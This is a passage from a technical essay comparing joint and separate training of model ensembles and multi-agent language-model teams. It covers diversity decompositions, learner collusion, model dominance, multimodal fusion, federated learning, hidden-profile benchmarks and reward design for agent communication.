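fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

If we square this and average over the members, the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves

average of (fⱼ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fⱼ − f̄)².

The last term, called the diversity, measures how much the members disagree. The ensemble's loss is therefore the members' average loss minus their diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in 1994.

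Suppose the target is 10, and consider two pairs of members:

| Predictions | Ensemble's prediction | Average member loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 12 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 17 | 10.5 | 42.5 | 42.25 | 0.25 |

Subtracting 5 from one prediction in the first pair and adding 5 to the other gives the second pair. This raises diversity and average member loss by 40 each and leaves the ensemble's loss unchanged. Separate training favours the first pair because it minimises each member's own loss, while joint training favours neither pair because it minimises the ensemble's loss.

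Both kinds of training belong to one family, with the loss

(1 − λ) × (average member loss) + λ × (ensemble loss).

Training is separate at λ = 0 and joint at λ = 1. By the identity, this loss also equals the average member loss minus λ times the diversity, so a larger λ rewards disagreement more. If λ is above 1, the members could lower the loss without limit just by moving their predictions further apart.

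A similar identity holds for classifiers. Their usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability they give to the correct label. If two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the ensemble's loss is 0.69. The average member loss is 1.20, so the diversity is the difference, 0.51. Two members that both give 0.5 have the same ensemble loss and no diversity.

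### Experiments that favoured separate training

In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) varied λ for networks of different sizes. They began with 256 networks, each with four hidden units, that classified images of clothing. When the networks were trained separately, the ensemble had an error of 16.3%. At λ = 0.95 the error was 10.3%, close to the 10.2% of one large network with the same number of parameters. A four-unit network is too small for the task, so these networks benefit from dividing the work.

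Larger networks gave the opposite result. The next table shows the percentage error of ensembles of DenseNets, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| λ | 16 small members | 8 medium members | 4 large members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate) | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| 1 (joint) | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

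In the jointly trained ensembles of large networks, one member became accurate and the others stayed inaccurate, so each ensemble was in effect a single network. Webb and colleagues called this model dominance. The member that was ahead after three passes through the training data always dominated at the end.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of classifiers with various rewards and penalties for diversity. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks. Penalising diversity left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good or better. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.5% accurate when the networks were trained separately, 71.1% at λ = 0.5 and 70.2% at λ = 0.9.

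Their explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct about most inputs. Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. On such images, disagreement can only do harm, because no probability can exceed 1. If two members give the right label an average probability of 0.99, neither can be below 0.98, so they can disagree much more only if at least one lowers its probability for that label. When the predicted quantity is unbounded, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and Abe and colleagues found that even large networks can then benefit from a reward for diversity.

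They also built more than 1,000 ensembles from separately trained networks. The best ensembles combined the most accurate networks, even though those networks agreed with each other the most. Choosing the most accurate members therefore works well here, though it did not for the buyer of two one-bit detectors.

### Learner collusion

The most direct comparison comes from Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. They trained ensembles of eight types of network on ImageNet, and separate training was more accurate for every type, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. Five SqueezeNets, which are much smaller, reached 56.3% separately and 42.7% jointly.

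Jeffares and colleagues use "learner collusion" to mean that members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average, as in the pair that predicts 4 and 17. They looked for signs of it in ensembles that predict a number from a table of data. As λ approached 1, diversity rose steeply, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. They then removed each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, and typically about half of the diversity disappeared. They also dropped some members at random, which did little damage at most values of λ but a lot near 1. Without its second member, the pair that predicts 9 and 12 has a loss of 1, while the pair that predicts 4 and 17 has a loss of 36 because nothing cancels the first member's shift.

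These tests are good evidence that jointly trained members come to depend on each other, but weaker evidence that this dependence causes the lower accuracy. Constant offsets cancel on new inputs as they do on training examples, so they are harmless as long as every member keeps running. The harm must come from offsets that vary with the input. For example, two members might be off by −5 and +5 on a training example but by −5 and +3 on a similar new one, which moves the ensemble's prediction by 1. Jeffares and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 grew under joint training, as expected under this account.

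*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, 2026) objects that collusion gains the members nothing. If the ensemble's loss stays the same, any increase in diversity comes with an equal increase in average member loss. The algebra supports this objection, since both pairs in the example have a loss of 0.25 and joint training does not push the members from the first pair to the second. But it does not push them back either, so members can drift apart by accident, which separate training would correct.

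### Training apart and tuning together

A designer can also train the components separately and choose only a few shared settings by the performance of the whole ensemble. The two-reading example shows why this might help. If the combiner averages the outputs, multipliers of 1/2, tuned for each component alone, leave an error of 3/8. With a shared multiplier a, the error is (1 − a)² + a²/2, which has a minimum of 1/3 at a = 2/3, although each component's own error rises from 1/2 to 5/9. With eight components, the best shared multiplier is 8/9 and the error is 1/9, compared with 9/32 if each is tuned alone. The best multiplier is larger for the ensemble because averaging removes much of the noise that the components let through.

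Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested this idea on photographs, graphs, tabular data and news articles, with ensembles of four or eight members. Among other settings, they tuned weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that stops a network from fitting noise. On three of the four datasets, the best penalty became weaker as the ensemble grew, as in the example. Tuning it for the whole ensemble reduced the error from 19.2% to 18.5% on the graphs and from 3.31% to 3.16% on the tabular data. The error on photographs did not change significantly, and on the news articles both methods chose the same penalty.

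Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling, gave a more consistent benefit. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt monitored the ensemble's loss instead of each member's, training ran longer and the ensemble's error fell, although the members' losses generally rose.

They also compared ways of correcting overconfident probabilities. On the photographs, correcting each network separately made the individual networks' probabilities more reliable but the ensemble's less reliable. One shared correction was generally better, though it sometimes harmed the ensemble on the graphs.

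Tuning the penalty jointly takes a lot of compute, because each candidate value requires training a whole ensemble. Joint stopping and correction add almost no compute, but they need examples that no member trains on. Reserving more of these leaves less data for training, and reserving 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best for the shared correction.

Ensembles of separately trained language models also help when text is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates the lowest loss that such ensembles and single models could reach on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. The ensembles' limit was clearly lower than that of a single model of any size. A student model eight times smaller than the ensemble kept 83% of the benefit after learning from the ensemble's outputs. The comparison did not include jointly trained ensembles, so it does not show that separate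 training is the best option.

### Members that receive no training signal

Lin, Frazier and colleagues traced the failure of joint training to the training steps themselves in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (November 2026). They trained ensembles of eight adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen language model, on 170,300 multiple-choice questions. The next table shows the losses on those training questions for the model Qwen3-4B.

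| λ | Ensemble loss | Average member loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint) | 0.2610 | 4.3658 |
| 0.99 | 0.1566 | 0.3840 |
| 0.9 | 0.0199 | 0.0607 |
| 0.8 | 0.0101 | 0.0253 |
| 0.7 | 0.0835 | 0.1332 |
| 0 (separate) | 0.0039 | 0.0051 |

Joint training minimises the ensemble loss directly, but its final loss was 67 times higher than that of separate training. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted ensemble would do well on its training questions. Each setting had only one run, and one badly fitted adapter accounts for the irregular result at λ = 0.7, but the gap between the two extremes of λ is very large.

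The cause, according to Lin and colleagues, is the way joint training divides the correction among the members. When an ensemble averages probabilities, each member's share of the training signal from a question is

rⱼ = pⱼ / (p₁ + … + p_M),

where pⱼ is the probability that member j gives to the correct answer. Suppose seven members give it a probability near 1 and the eighth gives it 0.001. The eighth member is the only one that needs correcting, but its share is about 0.00014, so it hardly changes. The ensemble's loss stays near ln(8/7) = 0.13 when it could be almost zero. At λ = 0.9, every member gets a share of at least 0.1/8 = 0.0125, which is nearly 90 times as much.

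Lin and colleagues found members in this state in a jointly trained ensemble based on Llama 3.2-3B. Three of the eight adapters gave the same answer letter to every question in one test set. Every adapter did worse than uniform guessing when used alone, even though the ensemble predicted well. Lin and colleagues then took the adapters from a joint run after one pass through the data and continued training at λ = 0.9. In this single trial, the weak adapters recovered within about 20 steps.

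Adding members made the problem worse. When the number of adapters rose from 8 to 16, the Llama model's loss on new questions rose from 0.61 to 0.96 under joint training, but fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39, at λ = 0.9. More capable language models approached the accuracy of separate training at higher values of λ. The two Qwen models came close at λ = 0.99, Llama 3.2-3B needed λ = 0.9, and the weakest model, Llama 3.2-1B, matched separate training only at λ = 0.

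On three of the four language models, however, test loss on new questions was lowest at a value of λ between the extremes, rather than with fully separate training.

A smaller experiment shows what joint training can gain when it succeeds. Lin and colleagues used labels that no single logistic regression, a very simple classifier, can predict well, but that a mixture of two kinds of logistic regression can. The lowest possible loss was 0.347. Joint runs that found the right mixture reached 0.362, but 9 of 24 ended stuck in a poor one. At λ = 0.99, which gives the members' own losses a weight of 0.01, all 24 runs found the right mixture, with a loss of 0.376. With a weight of 0.1 or more, the loss was between 0.425 and 0.475. Separate design therefore gave worse results in this case, and a very small weight on the members' own losses was enough to reliably get most of the benefit of joint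 training.

### Where joint training succeeds

Error-correcting decoders recover a message from a noisy transmission. In *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles*, Krieg, Bezner and ten Brink (2026) trained ten decoders to work on the same received signal. A combiner discards any output that is not a valid codeword and picks the most likely of the rest. In training, each transmission updates only the decoder that currently does best on it, so the decoders gradually specialise.

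Joint training reduced the share of transmissions that the ensemble failed to decode from 0.81% to 0.28%, although every decoder became worse on its own. Before training, both decoders in an average pair failed on 88.5% of the transmissions that at least one of them failed on. After training, the share was 31.5%. Separate training, in which every transmission updates all ten decoders, increased the ensemble's failures in the same experiment.

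Joint training suits this problem because the combiner selects one output instead of averaging and can check whether an output is valid. One successful decoder is therefore often enough, and the others' mistakes do little harm. The researchers also generated new transmissions for every training step, so the decoders could not memorise examples. All ten decoders started as slightly varied copies of a working one, so each probably did best on some transmissions from the beginning and therefore kept learning.

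Özdogan and colleagues had a similar success using magnetic recordings of brain activity to decode which of 39 speech sounds a person was hearing. Single recordings are very noisy, so the system combines up to 100 recordings of the same sound. One network scores all 39 sounds for each recording separately, and the system averages the scores across recordings. Accuracy was 64.1% when training optimised this average, but 11.3% when the network learned from single recordings and the researchers averaged its probabilities afterwards.

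The two methods in that comparison also differ in what they average, since one averages scores and the other averages probabilities. A simpler method, which averages the recordings before they enter the network, reached 56.5%. Training on averaged scores was the best of these methods in six of seven settings. The exception was a task in which a person imagined saying digits, where it reached 41.8% and averaging after training reached 52.6%.

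Özdogan and colleagues argue that this success casts doubt on learner collusion as an explanation. It does show that predictions can be more extreme under joint training and still work on new data. But their "members" are copies of one network with the same parameters, so if one adds a constant offset, they all do, and the offsets don't cancel. The copies also learn together, so none can end up less trained than the others. The experiment therefore avoids two ways ordinary joint training can go wrong.

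### Telling the explanations apart

Training loss is the most informative measurement. If joint training reaches a lower training loss than separate training but a higher test loss, the ensemble has overfitted, and collusion is a plausible reason. If both losses are higher, a pattern Lin and colleagues observed for adapters, the optimisation has failed. A larger gap between training and test loss, like the one Jeffares and colleagues measured, is not enough to distinguish these cases, because an ensemble can both fit and generalise badly.

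Another test would use training examples that never repeat, as Krieg and colleagues did, but simply average the members' outputs. The members could not then learn offsets that cancel only on memorised examples, but some could still receive too little signal. If joint training still failed, overfitting could not be the main cause of the failure.

Experimenters could also train the members separately until they are competent and then switch to the joint loss. If the training loss then fell further while the test loss rose, the joint loss would be causing overfitting. If both fell, the earlier failures probably happened because training took a poor path from its starting point.

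Values of λ just below 1 work well, but this does not show which explanation is correct. Adding a little of each member's own loss penalises diversity, which counters collusion, and also gives every member a minimum training signal, but these are two descriptions of the same change to the training steps.

Both explanations are quite likely correct in different cases. In an ensemble that averages numbers and minimises squared error, every member receives the same correction, proportional to f̄ − y. No member can get a smaller share than the others, so the mechanism Lin and colleagues describe cannot explain the drifting members in the tabular experiments. The adapters differ because their ensemble averages probabilities. Webb and colleagues averaged scores. In that setup, all members stop learning once one of them fits the training examples, which would produce a dominant member.

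### Members that see different inputs

The ensemble members discussed so far mostly received the same input. In other systems, one member might process sound and another images, or each might belong to a different company with its own records about the same customers. Joint training has a similar weakness in these systems, because the system can come to rely on the input that is quickest to learn from and learn little from the others.

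Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization*, explain this with information theory. The information that sound features a and image features v give about a label y is

I(y; a, v) = I(y; a) + I(y; v | a).

The last term is the information the images add once the sound is known. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, so there is 1 bit to learn, and the sound network already explains 0.95 bits on the training examples. The images can then add at most 0.05 bits, so joint training does little to improve the image network further. Separate training maximises I(y; a) and I(y; v) independently, so the sound network's progress does not affect the image network.

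The neglected input matters when conditions change, because a model that relies heavily on one input is sensitive to noise or gaps in it, as *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) warns. Many researchers have tried to adjust the training steps to favour the input the model learns more slowly, but the paper cites a theoretical result that such rebalancing cannot fully undo an early bias.

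Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, compared joint and separate training for systems of equal size. In the joint version, called late fusion, each input has its own network, and a final layer combines the networks' features. In the separate version, each of the same networks trains separately, and the system averages their scores. For one set of tests, Burenko and Vetrov paired different CIFAR-100 photographs of the same class and gave one input much less training data than the other.

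Late fusion beat a single network trained on the stronger input, but only when the two inputs were nearly balanced. The fused network usually fit the weaker input faster, and so learned less from the stronger one. Ensembles of separately trained networks did better at every level of imbalance, and beat five methods designed to correct the problem. Burenko and Vetrov report consistent results on real datasets of video, sound and text, for networks trained from scratch.

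When one input was very weak, the best pair was two networks for the stronger input, but ensembles of four or more did better when they also included the weaker input. Burenko and Vetrov's rule assigns members in proportion to 1 divided by each input's validation loss. With losses of 0.5 and 2, the proportions are 4 to 1, so an ensemble of five has one member for the weaker input and an ensemble of two has none. Applying the rule requires knowing both losses, but the networks don't have to be trained together.

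Separate training suits the paired photographs because they are close to conditionally independent, meaning that once the class is known, one photograph reveals almost nothing about the other. As with the detectors, members trained separately then do as well as members trained together if their scores are accurate, because averaging the scores ranks the classes in the same order as multiplying likelihood ratios.

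*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on models trained on a trillion tokens of language, image understanding and image generation data. Mixing the three kinds of data gave better results on visual tasks than training on them in separate stages, whichever of the six possible orders the stages followed. This favours training together, but the separate stages all changed the same network, so a later stage could damage what an earlier one had learned, which cannot happen to the separate members of an ensemble.

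### Organisations that hold different features

In vertical federated learning, companies that hold different facts about the same cases can train a shared model without exchanging the raw data. As *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) explains, no company can calculate the training loss alone, because each prediction needs every company's features. The companies therefore have to communicate throughout training and whenever they use the model.

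*Vertical Federated Learning for Failure-Cause Identification in Disaggregated Microwave Networks* (2025) tested this approach on telecommunications equipment with three data owners. The shared models were almost as good as a model trained on all the data together, and up to 13% more accurate than the owners' own models. That gain does not measure the loss from separate design alone, because each owner's model also had less information. Measuring that loss would require combining the owners' separate predictions and comparing the result with the shared model.

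A compromise is to leave the local networks fixed and fit only the final step jointly. *VAFL* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with regularised least squares, which finds the best weights for all the parties' features in one calculation. In the two-reading example, the same procedure would give each reading its jointly optimal weight of one third. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) reports that stitching, which connects separately trained networks through their internal layers, can also improve on a plain ensemble when the parties cannot share data.

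These methods may be easier to adopt than full joint training. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that real deployments remain limited and that few or no methods work in some common situations.

### When the label depends on a combination of inputs

Separate training fails completely if each input is useless without the other. The simplest example is exclusive-or, where two inputs a and b are independent fair coin tosses and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Given only a or only b, the probability that the label is 1 is always one half, so two separately trained predictors always output one half. These outputs contain no information about the label, so no combiner can do better than guessing. A joint designer can have each component report its bit and the combiner compare them, which always gives the right label. The whole shortfall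 therefore comes from designing the components separately, and none of it comes from splitting the inputs between them.

Joint training is not enough if the combiner only adds scores. Suppose the components contribute s(a) and t(b), and the system answers 1 when the sum is positive. It would need

s(0) + t(1) > 0 and s(1) + t(0) > 0,

s(0) + t(0) < 0 and s(1) + t(1) < 0.

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second, so at most three of the four cases can satisfy these conditions.

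Late fusion with a single linear layer, which Burenko and Vetrov use in their main comparison, has this additive form, as does a least-squares fit to the features of several parties. Neither can represent exclusive-or, so comparing late fusion with an averaging ensemble does not show how much a task depends on such combinations of inputs. Burenko and Vetrov also tested some networks that mix the inputs earlier, and the ensembles still performed better. On their datasets, either the combinations matter little or these networks failed to learn them.

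Most real tasks are less extreme, which makes the problem easier to miss. Suppose a system must decide whether a speaker approves of something. The words are praise or criticism equally often, and the tone is sincere 90% of the time and sarcastic otherwise, whatever the words are. A predictor given only the words is right 90% of the time. A predictor given only the tone does no better than chance, because approval is equally common in both tones. An ensemble of the two is 90% accurate and wrong about every sarcastic remark. If the two predictors' scores are chosen jointly and then added, the ensemble can reach 95%. A combiner that reverses the meaning of the words when the tone is sarcastic is always right.

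## Teams of language models with divided information

The two predictors in the sarcasm example could send only scores to a combiner. Language-model agents can exchange whole sentences, so an agent that hears the tone can describe it to an agent that reads the words. If the agents can communicate easily and accurately, a team can pool everything its members know, and the loss from distributed information should be close to zero. In practice, teams of language models often fail to share important facts, even when one model with all the facts would find the answer easily.

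### Facts that only one agent has

Social psychologists have studied this problem since 1985 with a test called the hidden profile. A group has to choose between several options. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and the right option becomes clear only when the group combines them. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

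Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the test for language models. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide blocks the hill's walking trails. Each agent has one private fact:

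- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

None of the four facts looks decisive alone, but the first two together rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel. The right choice is therefore North Hill, which still has a driveway.

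Discussion may not help, even if no agent prefers to mention shared facts. Suppose each agent mentions each fact it knows with a probability of 0.3. A fact that all four agents know then comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, but a private fact with a probability of only 0.3. All four private facts come up in less than 1% of discussions. The agents therefore mostly repeat the shared facts, which favour a wrong option.

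The benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and Li and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with divided facts before any discussion. They tested 15 models, with each team made of copies of one model. Single agents with complete information were right 80.7% of the time on average, while teams with divided information were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. The best team, made of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for the same model with all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably form better teams.

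Human groups have similar trouble. On three of the tasks, discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, still below the 60.4% that people reached with complete information. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams rose from 0.8% to 23.3% on the same tasks, compared with 73.3% for one agent with all the facts.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed the form of the discussion on 18 tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
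|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents start with the same divided facts in every row, and a good rule for what to say almost eliminates the 50-point gap. Very little of the gap therefore comes from dividing the information itself. The ordinary agents fail because nobody designed how they communicate for a team whose members know different things.

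Asking the agents to share information is less reliable than having software attach the facts. In a test of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, telling the agents to share all their information raised accuracy to only 46.7%, and telling them that their information differed raised it to 36.7%. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either, as accuracy peaked at 23.3% with 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% with 20.

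The agents can easily share everything they know here because each has only a few sentences of information. Agents that have each read a thousand pages must choose what to report, and they may not know which details matter to the others.

A discussion rule that helps teams of one model can harm teams of another. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to argue against the others, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but that of Gemini 2.5 Flash teams fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. A designer who tunes the rules for one model should therefore test them again after switching to another. The exact scores are probably out of date, since the newest OpenAI models in the study are from the GPT-5 generation.

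### When a team beats one agent

The hidden-profile test forces a team to work with divided information. Engineers often have a choice, because one agent could read everything and do the whole task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Isolated:** the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
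- **Peer discussion:** the agents debate with one another and reach a consensus.
- **Coordinator:** one agent assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another.

The comparison covers 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every structure had the same instructions and tools and about the same total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. With unequal budgets, a team might win only because it used more computation. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

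| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (coordinator) | +57% (isolated) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (peer discussion) | −35% (isolated) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% (peer discussion) | −11% (isolated) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% (isolated) | −19% (coordinator) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (isolated) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (isolated) |

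Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. Planning in Minecraft does not divide as well. A single agent could craft an item by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting agent did anything necessary.

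Messages also use up the token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per attempt, a team with a coordinator about 28 and a hybrid team about 44. A budget of 4,800 tokens, spread evenly, allows about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent, 170 for the team with a coordinator and 110 for the hybrid team. When one agent can hold the whole task in memory, dividing the work introduces a loss from distributed information.

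Kim and colleagues also used the tokens in the agents' work logs to estimate how errors grow. With the single agent set at 1, the factor was 17.2 for isolated agents, 7.8 for peer discussion and 4.4 for a team with a coordinator. These factors measure the extra work caused by errors, and are much larger than the change in final failures. Averaged over all tasks, the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, teams with a coordinator 53.7%, and isolated agents 63.0%, about 1.2 times as often as the single agent. The isolated agents' result is also partly due to nothing comparing their outputs before joining them.

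The paper proposes a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fits 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, but its statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term that directly measures this effect is no longer clearly significant after correcting for multiple comparisons or for repeated use of the same six benchmarks. How well a task can be split among agents may explain much of the pattern.

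Few of these teams combine different models. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on the web research task. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. Those that used peer discussion scored 2 points higher, a gain that Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member. Thirteen teams are too few to show how models from different companies work together, and the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the leading models.

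### Rewarding messages for their information

Agents might share more if training rewarded them for it. The team's final answer gives each agent little guidance, because a team can succeed despite useless messages or fail despite useful ones. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, instead reward each message for the information it adds. Their method, CoSIR, uses an artificial task in which a program can calculate that amount:

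1. The program fills in a table that rates four options on five attributes, with each rating −1, 0 or +1. The option with the highest total is the right answer.
2. It gives each of two to four agents part of the table. In some versions, the ratings that everybody sees favour a wrong option, as in a hidden profile.
3. The agents take turns writing ordinary sentences. A parser, which training does not change, extracts each rating that an agent states or requests.
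4. From the ratings each agent knows, the program calculates the probability p that the right option is the best one. The agent's surprise is −log₂ p, which is 2 bits if p is 1/4, 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 0 if the agent can be certain.
5. A statement earns a reward for reducing the total surprise of the agents who hear it. A request earns a reward for the reduction that a truthful answer would bring.
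6. The agents also give private answers. They earn a reward for choosing an option that their information favours and for correctly adding up the ratings they know.

For example, if a rating raises p from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each one's surprise falls by 1 bit, so the statement is worth 2 bits. The program counts only 70% of this, because ordinary messages in the training task have a 30% chance of not reaching a listener. Repeating a rating everyone knows adds no information and receives a small penalty. An invented rating cannot earn a positive reward, even if it is right by chance.

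A true rating can also mislead temporarily. The best option may have one bad rating, and an agent that reports that rating first lowers the others' confidence in the option. CoSIR does not make the information reward negative in this case, so agents have no reason to hide an unfavorable rating.

Training uses self-play, with one model playing every role. At each turn, the model writes 16 possible messages from the same position. The program scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. It then uses the scores to adjust the model, and the updated model plays the next games.

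Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven other tasks, including hidden profiles, calculations on divided data and questions whose supporting paragraphs were held by different agents. They also trained the same models on the same artificial task while rewarding only the team's final outcome. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks.

| Model | Before training | Reward for final outcome only | CoSIR |
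|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7% | 30.2% | 33.7% |

CoSIR improved every model's average on every task, although some gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On the hidden-profile tasks, it added 10.8, 7.3 and 6.2 percentage points for the three models in the table's order. Training on the outcome alone added 3.1, 1.9 and 7.3 points, so it did slightly better than CoSIR for Gemma.

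The agents' behaviour changed only modestly. On the hidden-profile tasks, the share of private facts that agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 9.9% to only 15.3% for Gemma. These models are also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may have less to gain.

The experiment shows that training for teamwork can help, but it does not show that the members have to train together. All the agents in a team are copies of one trained model, and Chen and colleagues did not pair them with untrained agents or with trained agents from another model family. Such a cross-play test might go well, because the parser gives credit only for ratings stated in understandable language, so a private code like those of the Hanabi agents would receive no credit.

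### Training agents one at a time or together

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System*, compared two ways of training a system that answers questions about long conversations. An extraction agent picks out facts, a profile agent summarises the user's preferences, and a retrieval agent uses a selection of these memories to answer the question. In what the paper calls independent training, one agent learns at a time while the others stay fixed. This is closer to sequential than to separate design, because each agent learns with the other two in place.

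The table gives the accuracy on multiple-choice questions for three lengths of conversation, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 46% | 44% |
| One agent at a time | 57% | 61% | 59% |
| Together, rewarded for the final answer | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Together, each rewarded for its own task | 57% | 65% | 61% |
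| Together, with both rewards | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Together, with both rewards and adaptive shares | 64% | 70% | 66% |

The full method beats training one agent at a time by 7 to 9 points. Mao and colleagues describe existing one-at-a-time methods as basing their reward on the final answer. Joint training with that reward gains only 1 to 3 points, and the rest of the improvement comes from better feedback for each agent.

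An extraction agent, for example, also earns a reward for keeping the facts the question needs and leaving out others. The adaptive version gives an agent a larger share of the reward for the final answer if the system tends to answer correctly in the attempts where that agent does its own task well. Designers could probably use some of this feedback without training all the agents at once.

Joint training was also quicker. For conversations of 128,000 tokens, it took 350 steps, while training the three agents in turn took 790. Each step takes about the same amount of computation in both methods, because the fixed agents still have to run to produce an answer.

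### A baseline that does not fit every agent

Joint training can also go badly wrong. A common method for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at the same question and compares their rewards. If an attempt has reward R, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, every action in that attempt receives the feedback

A = (R − μ)/σ.

A positive value makes the actions more likely in future, and a negative value makes them less likely.

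In a team, some agents may act mostly in attempts that go badly. Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and one fails with a reward of 0, so the mean reward μ is 0.9 and the standard deviation σ is 0.3. A search agent acts once in a successful attempt and three times in the failed one. Its feedback is +0.33 for the action in the successful attempt and −3 for each action in the failed one, an average of −2.17. For an agent that acts once in every attempt, the average feedback is 0.

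Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, prove that such a mismatch can make training unstable. If agent k's actions have a mean reward of μₖ and a standard deviation of σₖ, the main part of the average squared size of its training steps is multiplied by

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ².

For the search agent, μₖ is 0.25 and σₖ² is 0.1875, so the factor is 0.61/0.09, or about 6.8. The correction is to replace μ and σ with each agent's μₖ and σₖ. The search agent's feedback is then +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which averages to zero, and the factor is exactly 1.

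Feng and colleagues tested this on a team that answers questions by searching documents. One agent decides whether the team needs more evidence, another searches, and a third answers. When each agent was a separately trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the team learned under ordinary GRPO to stop calling the search agent, and it averaged 28.0%. With the correction, it averaged 43.8%. A single agent trained by GRPO reached 42.1%, so the correction mostly prevented a failure and left the team only slightly ahead of the single agent.

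When all three agents shared one set of parameters, the correction raised the score only from 41.5% to 42.5%. In mathematics, where one agent solved problems and another checked the solutions, it added 2.2 to 4.5 points. The correction does not solve the credit assignment problem, because every action in an attempt still gets feedback from the same team reward.

A poor result from joint training may reflect the training method, as with the ensembles. An experimenter who compared a single agent with the uncorrected search team would have wrongly concluded that three agents are much worse than one at this task.

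### Training the coordinator or the whole team

A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by training only the coordinator and leaving the other agents unchanged. This is a form of sequential design, and the same general-purpose agents can still work in other systems.

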